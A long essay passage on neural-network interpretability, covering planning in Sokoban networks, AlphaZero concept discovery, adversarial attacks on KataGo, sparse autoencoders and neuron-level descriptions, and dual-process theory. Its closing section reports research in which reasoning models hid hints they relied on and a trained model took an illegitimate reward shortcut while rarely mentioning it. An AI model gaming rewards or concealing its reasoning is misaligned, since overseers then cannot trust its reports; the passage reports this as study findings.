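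Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. Over the first few steps of a level, the plan became longer and better while the player often walked in circles. A recurrent network does another round of computation at every step, so this harmless walking gave it more time to plan before it had to push a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found that training rewards this habit. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) then described how the network's parts carry out the planning. Channels hold a path, and kernels, which are small blocks of weights, extend it.

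This is a much better candidate for a symbolic account than anything yet found in Leela. Its main variable, a direction for each square, has an obvious meaning, and its main operation extends a path. But people already had programs that solve Sokoban by extending paths, and much of the difficulty in chess is judging a position after the calculation stops.

### Concepts from games that people don't play

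If AlphaZero judges positions in ways that people don't, a list of human concepts can't capture all of its skill. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find what such a list would miss and teach it to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's activations.

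They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and several inferior lines that it rejected. They then looked for a vector v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Such a vector points towards something that the chosen line has more of, such as active pieces. They reversed the inequality to find concepts that the chosen line avoids.

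A vector found in this way might fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each one could be used to teach another network. They collected other positions that satisfied the vector's inequalities, and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions, tested it on the rest, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

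The remaining vectors also had to be new. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector better than the same number of directions from human games. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

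The novelty test measures how AlphaZero's network represents the two sets of games, so it can't prove that no person has ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the elements of a new concept may be familiar. In one example, most players would develop a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose without that pawn move.

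### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all thanked in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each player first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper lists the scores without the players' names.

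| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Each change is a whole number, and with eight gains, two losses and this average, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain is still probably more than chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

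The players may also have improved for reasons unrelated to the concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, anyone might start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players search for such moves anyway. When teaching networks, they could check for unrelated improvement by training the student on random positions, but they had no comparable group of grandmasters. They could have tested each player on some concepts whose examples that player hadn't studied.

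A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position where White was a pawn down but had more space. In a later puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could hold on to extra material. AlphaZero gave more weight to space and active pieces. The grandmaster knew all these considerations but would have had to learn to weigh them as AlphaZero did.

Nobody told the players a rule or named a concept. Schut and colleagues say that their method doesn't produce a written description, and that any description would resemble existing concepts because it would have to use existing words. When they tried to describe the concept behind the bishop move, they said it involved exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals. That description fits a great deal of good chess, and nobody could find the bishop move from it. The grandmaster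 who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two by looking at examples, much as chess students have always learned.

Whereas McGrath and colleagues recovered human concepts and the work on Leela and Sokoban recovered procedures, Schut and colleagues recovered new concepts that people can learn by example. If the gains are real, the grandmasters acquired part of AlphaZero's intuition without anyone putting it into words. A concept's vector defines it mathematically, and a computer can measure how strongly any position activates it, but people still lack a definition they can use. The vector also doesn't yet give a causal account of AlphaZero's play. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers showed that strengthening a concept's vector can improve AlphaZero's choice of moves, but they tested familiar strategic themes, not the newly discovered concepts.

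### A ring of stones

People can also mistakenly think a network has learned a concept they already have a word for. In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by placing a stone on the last empty point next to it. A group that can't be captured is alive. Strong players judge at a glance which groups are alive, and since Go programs beat them, people naturally assumed that the programs' networks had learned the same concept.

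Tony Wang and colleagues cast doubt on this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo plays elsewhere, as though the ring were safe, until the ring can no longer be saved. The method worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use it without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

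KataGo's developers added such positions to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries could still beat it using rings. One won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023. After the developers added more examples, another adversary with a larger ring won 56% against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The original attack had won more often, so the extra training helped, but people could easily deal with all the new shapes. The researchers also tried a transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network, and newly trained adversaries beat that too.

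A person judges whether a group is alive by whether the opponent can fill the points around it, and the same test works for a ring. KataGo's judgements match a person's in ordinary games, but evidently depend on something that fails for rings. The defeats alone don't show what that is, and it might be a different concept or the human concept computed by a method that fails when a group closes on itself. Either way, "KataGo recognises which groups are alive" is an approximate description that holds only for a limited range of positions, like the label "both inputs are on" for a unit in the three-line network. Testing a probe only on ordinary games could have produced a nearly perfect score for that description, because such games seldom contain the positions where it is wrong.

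## Can a large network be described in meaningful parts?

The label "alive" fits KataGo's judgement in ordinary games, but for many parts of a network, researchers could find no label that seemed to fit. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are a problem for any symbolic account, because a rule that mentions the cat-and-car neuron doesn't specify whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

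### Three features in two neurons

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but the network needs to record three features: cat, car and tree. It can give each feature a direction, 120° from the other two:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

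If a picture contains several of these things, the network adds their directions together. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results, and replacing the sum with zero if it is negative.

| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Tree reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
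| car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tree | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it appears alone. When two appear together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three appear, it recovers none of them. But if each one occurs independently in 1% of pictures, two or more coincide in only about three pictures in 10,000, so the network can store a third feature with very little loss of accuracy. The drawback for researchers is that neither neuron has a meaning of its own. Neuron 1, for example, has the same activation for a car as for a tree.

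In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress lists of numbers, each representing a feature, into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When most of the numbers were usually zero, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, sometimes arranging five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

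However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, the simplest of which is a rotation. If the network only had to store cat and car, it could use the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would respond to both features, but the directions would be perpendicular, so a researcher could separate the features completely by choosing different axes.

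### Unmixing the activations

If superposition is the cause, a researcher has to recover the directions before reading anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to do this. It takes the activations x of one layer and rewrites them as a sum of a few features chosen from a long list, the dictionary:

f = max(0, W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

Here f holds the strength of every feature in the dictionary, each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, b and c are biases, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to make this loss as small as possible over many inputs:

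loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises differences between the reconstruction and the original. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of W₂ have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

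In 2023, a team at Anthropic applied this method to a language model with 512 neurons in a single layer and obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that artificially activating a feature changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, and that different models yielded largely the same features. A year later, the company extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers amplified it, the model produced answers identifying itself as the bridge.

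### Why confidence fell

The reconstructions left out a lot. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and reported in 2024 that running GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations made it perform like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Wes Gurnee found in the same year that reconstructed activations changed GPT-2's predictions more than random changes of the same size did, so the missing part wasn't harmless noise. Part of the error comes from the loss, which is lowest when the autoencoder understates a feature's strength. If the true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, for example, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder reports 0.9. Later designs corrected this bias but still left some error. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, speculating that much of a network may be "effectively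 unobservable dark matter".

The penalty also influences which features the autoencoder finds. In the example with two neurons, it could describe a picture of a cat and a car with both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If its dictionary had a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), it could describe the same activations with a single feature, for a penalty of λ. The penalty therefore favors a combined "cat-and-car" feature if the two often occur together, even though the network stores them separately. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues found a related effect in features for a word's first letter. A feature that seemed to represent "begins with S" would fail to respond to a particular S-word because a narrower feature for that word also encoded its first letter.

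Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 appeared in both runs. This casts doubt on the idea that the method uncovers a fixed list of parts that the network uses. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* adds that features often turned out vaguer than their labels. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label.

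Other researchers trained autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random. The resulting features had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models, even though a random network has learned nothing. One possible reason is that the text itself consists of sparse, overlapping features, which a random network largely preserves. Some features in trained models clearly reflect learning, but the usual average scores don't distinguish them from the rest.

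Researchers also tested autoencoder features on practical tasks. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on these features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that a simple linear probe detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples, so the comparison doesn't show that the features are meaningless. But if the dictionary had contained the model's own variable for harmful intent, that one feature should have done about as well as the probe.

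### The cat, the car and the V

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published through Goodfire on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that the field went wrong a step earlier, by assuming that a network's neurons had to be untangled before anyone could read them. Cammarata helped introduce both the cat-and-car neuron and the idea of superposition, but he now thinks that the neurons themselves are the network's readable parts. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

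When Cammarata looked again at the pictures that activated the neuron once described as "cat or car", he saw that a cat's face and the front of a car, viewed at an angle, both have a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while round shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases matter because it's easy to find something that any two pictures have in common. Unlike "cat or car", the new description gives a reason to expect a response to a pool table, though it may still be too broad. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the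 neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V as their shared feature.

The main example of superposition at work came from the same network. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and Olah and Cammarata had assumed that later neurons would combine these to recover the car feature. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

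Cammarata also tested why almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been interpretable. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition results from having too few neurons, neurons in the small versions should have responded to mixtures of unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories, such as all cars, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This is good evidence that the architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1's neurons, although Cammarata himself judged which neurons were interpretable.

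He proposes that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation. As a neuron learns, it begins to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think it mixed unrelated things. *I Can See Everything*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes the essay at length, includes another case. A neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses contained words with "pr" once decoded, and the Bengali fitted the pattern once translated.

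### What the 90% counts

The essay's most quoted numbers come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In this kind of model, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. Because he counts poles separately, a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two poles with one job each.

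Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This matters for the "iy" neuron because, although every step in its growth makes sense, a long enough chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two ideas. The neuron's history explains why it has these roles, but a rule that mentions the neuron would still have to list them, because "iy" and "do it yourself" are different conditions.

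Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. The percentages also depend on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages do. He considers the exact number less important than why things share a neuron, and included it because early readers wanted at least a rough figure. He also suggests simply treating a neuron with two or three meanings as having two or three meanings, which works for a symbolic account as long as the list stays short.

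The size of the apparent improvement is harder to defend because, as thezvi points out, nobody has measured it like for like. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most lenient measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Chance would usually move that result by no more than about four percentage points, but the two figures come from different tests. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons and then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and a neuron counted as interpretable only if the predictions scored high. The newer figure is a judgement about whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can easily pass the newer test and fail the older one, because knowing its topic isn't enough to predict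 how strongly it will respond to each word. The comparison between 1.7% and the 90% for Qwen3-32B is even less equal, because the model and the unit of counting also changed.

Nanda's worry about completeness would remain even if every neuron had a single meaning. Hindustan Times illustrates it with a neuron for pointed objects that, together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Neither label would hint at the plan. Likewise, the labels "sum" and "carry" don't show how the three-line network combines the two.

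### From descriptions to predictions

The promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November with more demanding tests. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations in every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So a description of what a neuron does at its strongest covers most of what it contributes.

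They sorted each neuron's strong activations into modes by which other parts of the model caused them and which used the result. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. A model given a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and simulated its strong activations from its description, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that this method could have repaired. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

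The simulation is the most informative of these because it uses the description inside the model, much as Nanda and colleagues did with their formulas for modular addition. The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If a neuron responded to one passage in 1,000, and the description were wrong equally often for passages that activate the neuron and passages that don't, it would give about 50 false positives for every correct one.

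*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that the usual evidence against neurons as units of explanation came partly from measuring in the wrong place. Earlier comparisons had used the output of an MLP layer, where each number already mixes the contributions of all the neurons. When the researchers used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects were about 100 times smaller. With a better method for ranking the neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to the number of autoencoder features needed.

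Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name John in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Gospels. The tool is called John the Ripper, and John is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

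All this evidence concerns neurons, but their outputs can still overlap in the vector passed between layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 MLP neurons add their outputs to a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, their output directions couldn't all be perpendicular. Later attention heads read from this vector, so something like the table of cats, cars and trees may still describe what they receive.

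The texts that researchers choose also limit the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold for gibberish, for prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, or for patterns a model must learn from the prompt. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, but a description fitted to ordinary text could fail in those cases, as the label "alive" did in Go.

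### 286,000 neurons for one token

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many of the descriptions a reader would need if all of them were right. The test keeps the strongest neurons for each token, switches the others off, and finds the smallest number that keeps the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's companion paper. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises steeply.

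| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person who spent ten seconds on each description would need 33 days without sleep to read about the neurons that matter for a single token in the largest Gemma model. They would then have to work out how the neurons combine, and the model's roughly 1.3 million neurons form nearly 900 billion pairs.

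These figures come from a pseudonymous blog post that nobody has formally reviewed. The test is also stricter for large models in one respect, because their loss is lower and 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. Still, the results make it unlikely that larger networks are easier to read as a whole just because each neuron has a narrower role. They also change the original figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues left out the neurons in a shared expert that processes every token. With those neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%.

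Narrower questions need far fewer parts. About 200 neurons were enough for verb agreement because the researchers held all the others at their average activations and measured only the model's preference between two forms of a verb. The 286,000 preserve nearly everything the model predicts about the next token. This difference in scope may help explain why Cammarata can find 90% of neuron poles readable while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models. *Media Monitor* (2026) gives Hilton's estimate in its summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Identifying a neuron's topic is different from explaining a model's computation, and progress on one can bring little progress on the other.

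### Knowledge that can't be shortened

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in 2019 that a long description may be unavoidable. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. After training, its skill depends on millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about the appearance of many kinds of object. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that the code is far easier to understand than the trained network, and suspected that the same holds for brains.

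The capitals of the world's countries are a simple example of knowledge that is hard to compress. Nothing about the word "France" implies "Paris", so no rule for producing the capitals is much shorter than a list of them. Language models can store many such lists. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a seven-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

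People can understand how a network uses a long list without learning every entry, just as they understand how a telephone directory works without learning the numbers. A symbolic account of the facts a model knows could therefore have a short part explaining how the model looks them up and a long part listing them, which nobody would need to read in full. The evidence from neurons is mildly encouraging. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

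Judgement is harder to separate into a lookup procedure and the content it draws on. A chess network's evaluation of a position, or the heuristics language models use in arithmetic, may consist of thousands of small adjustments with no separate lookup procedure. If so, an account that left out the adjustments would leave out most of the skill. Lillicrap and Kording didn't prove that this is the usual case. One network first memorised the answers to modular addition problems, but further training replaced them with a method that can be described on a page. Nobody can tell in advance how much of a larger network's description would shrink in the same way.

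Finding a short account can be hard even if one exists. Even GPT-2 small has 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) sets of attention heads that could form a circuit. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) studied such searches mathematically for simple feedforward networks. They proved that many of the questions researchers ask, such as which is the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, are intractable, meaning that no known method can answer them for every network without the running time growing impractically fast as networks get larger. For many of these questions, even approximating the answer is intractable.

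These results concern the worst case. Training may produce networks that are easier to search than the ones in the proofs, and researchers do find useful circuits. Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest problems that a computer can solve quickly. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and has at least one part it can't do without. A program can put the neurons in any order, remove the first half, and test whether the behaviour remains. Depending on the result, it removes more neurons or puts some back, halving the range left to search each time. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. But the resulting circuit may include many parts that play no role, so the explanation can be much longer than necessary.

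### Letting machines read

Cammarata proposes handling the problem of size by having AI agents run the experiments. He expects the work to become easier as it proceeds because each explanation, like an answer in a crossword, limits what its neighbours can be. Tigges and colleagues have shown that agents can write descriptions and a computer can test them, so people can use the 1.3 million entries without anyone reading them all first. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports an early practical test. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons to detect harmful text, and these neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

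Machine readers save people labour, but they can't make an account shorter than the knowledge it describes, and the results of Adolfi and colleagues apply to computers as much as to people. A computer can check a compact proof, but an explanation has to end with something a person can understand. If an agent reduces 286,000 descriptions to a paragraph, somebody still has to test whether the paragraph is faithful by using it to predict what happens when the neurons change.

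Agents are better suited to answering one question at a time, as programmers do when they search a large codebase that none of them has read in full. This works well if someone knows what to ask. Nobody would think to ask about pointed objects and socks, so an agent would have to look for dangerous combinations without being told which ones. With 900 billion pairs in one model, it could examine only a small fraction of them closely.

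## Are networks the intuitive half of a two-process mind?

People could ask a language model how it does something instead of having agents read its neurons. Whether the answer would be useful depends on the kind of skill. Most people can describe how they did a long multiplication, but not how they recognised a friend. Many psychologists explain this difference by dividing thought into two kinds of process, one fast and automatic and the other slow and deliberate. AI researchers have often compared neural networks to the fast kind. If the comparison holds, a network should be as bad at describing how its skills work as people are at describing how their intuitions do.

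### Type 1 and Type 2

Steven Sloman's *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* (1996) describes an associative system, which works by similarity and by what has occurred together, and a rule-based system, which manipulates symbols. The division resembles Smolensky's two processors. Sloman's main evidence came from problems that draw people to two contradictory answers at once. In the best-known problem, Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet people who understand this often still feel that the longer description fits her better, as though a separate process kept producing the wrong answer.

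Other psychologists added many more contrasts, and Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich cut the list down in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They define Type 1 processing as processing that runs by itself once triggered and doesn't need working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about. Type 2 processing needs working memory and lets people suppose things they don't believe, as when a chess player imagines a move. The two types typically differ in speed, consciousness and rule-following, but these differences don't define them. Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, which Type 2 processing may correct. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the idea famous under the names System 1 and System 2, though he warned that the two systems are fictitious characters.

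David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that the features don't go together. A mental process can be conscious or unconscious, intended or unintended, efficient or effortful, and controllable or not. These four distinctions allow 16 combinations. A theory of two types implies that only two of them should be common, but Melnikoff and Bargh found no evidence for that. An experienced typist, for example, types on purpose and can stop at will, but types with little effort and often can't say where the keys are.

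Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues replied that they had never claimed the features always go together, which is why they define the types by only two, working memory and autonomy. This answers the objection but weakens the theory, because knowing that a process is fast then doesn't settle whether it follows rules or whether anyone can describe it. Fast answers needn't be wrong either. In 2017, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer logic problems immediately and then again after reflection. Most people who were right after reflection had also been right immediately.

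### One pass or many

How well the comparison fits a language model depends on whether we look at a single forward pass or at the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. The first two rows of the table list the defining features, and the other rows list typical ones.

| Type 1 / Type 2 in people | One forward pass | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
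| No working memory / working memory | Holds intermediate results only in activations | Stores intermediate results as text |
| Runs by itself / can suppose things | Runs in full on every input | Can explore an idea and reject it |
| Fast / slow | Same number of layers for every token | Usually longer for harder problems |
| Associative / rule-based | Can be either | Can be either |
| Hard to report / easy to report | No commentary | A commentary that may be incomplete |

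A model with 80 layers can take at most 80 layers' worth of sequential steps to produce a token. Suppose the model reads a list of swaps among five cups in a row and has to work out their final order. If a widely believed but unproved assumption in complexity theory is correct, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length. A model that writes down the new order after each swap can do it easily. Each written token goes back in at the first layer, so 100 tokens allow up to 8,000 layers in sequence. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that writing out steps overcomes the limit.

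A chain of thought resembles Type 2 processing in one respect, although some people would call it only repeated Type 1 processing because forward passes produce every word. Human deliberation also consists partly of automatic steps. Someone working out 17 × 24 on paper doesn't deliberate about 7 × 4, because 28 comes to mind automatically. Type 2 processing in people differs in that working memory holds results between the steps, and the written text is a reasonable counterpart to that memory.

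The model also has memory outside the text, because its attention heads can retrieve activations from earlier tokens. But a head at layer 30 can use only what earlier tokens had computed by layer 29, so information can return to the first layer only as a written token. A calculation with more sequential steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through the text, though the text needn't be complete or readable.

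### Adding deliberation

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in a 2019 lecture that networks had become good at System 1 tasks and that researchers should now give them System 2 abilities. His 2017 paper *The Consciousness Prior* had proposed a bottleneck that would let through only a few abstract variables at a time, of the kind people can name in a sentence. A network built this way would be partly explainable in symbolic terms by design. Ron Sun's CLARION, an older computer model of the mind, goes further by pairing networks with explicit rules, and it can turn something its networks have learned into a rule.

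AI companies mostly took a different route and trained ordinary transformers to write long chains of thought. The resulting models behave like people in some respects. For example, Andrea de Varda and colleagues found in 2025 that the models write more on problems that take people longer to solve.

Tests designed for people give the comparison mixed support. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that, among models that preceded ChatGPT, larger ones increasingly gave the intuitive wrong answers to new versions of such puzzles. The ChatGPT models usually answered correctly, often after writing out their reasoning. They remained accurate when the researchers prevented them from writing it out, so their immediate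 answers had improved too.

Deliberation can also hurt performance. People get worse at judging whether a string of letters follows an artificial grammar if they try to put the grammar into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues found the same in models. On a grammar task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons in text, scored as much as 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly. Reasoning in text also made models worse at recognising faces and at learning categories with exceptions, but not at three other kinds of task where deliberation hurts people. The results support the comparison only for some skills.

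### The reasons people and models give

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence about how people explain their own behaviour in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers picked what they thought was the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, as an observer would, rather than by examining how they decided.

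K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people who think aloud while solving a problem can usually report accurately what is passing through working memory. They give wrong answers when asked about processes that never passed through it, such as the effect of position on the shoppers' choices.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity wasn't the reason. The researchers also trained a model in six settings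 where it could earn rewards through an illegitimate shortcut. It learned to take the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

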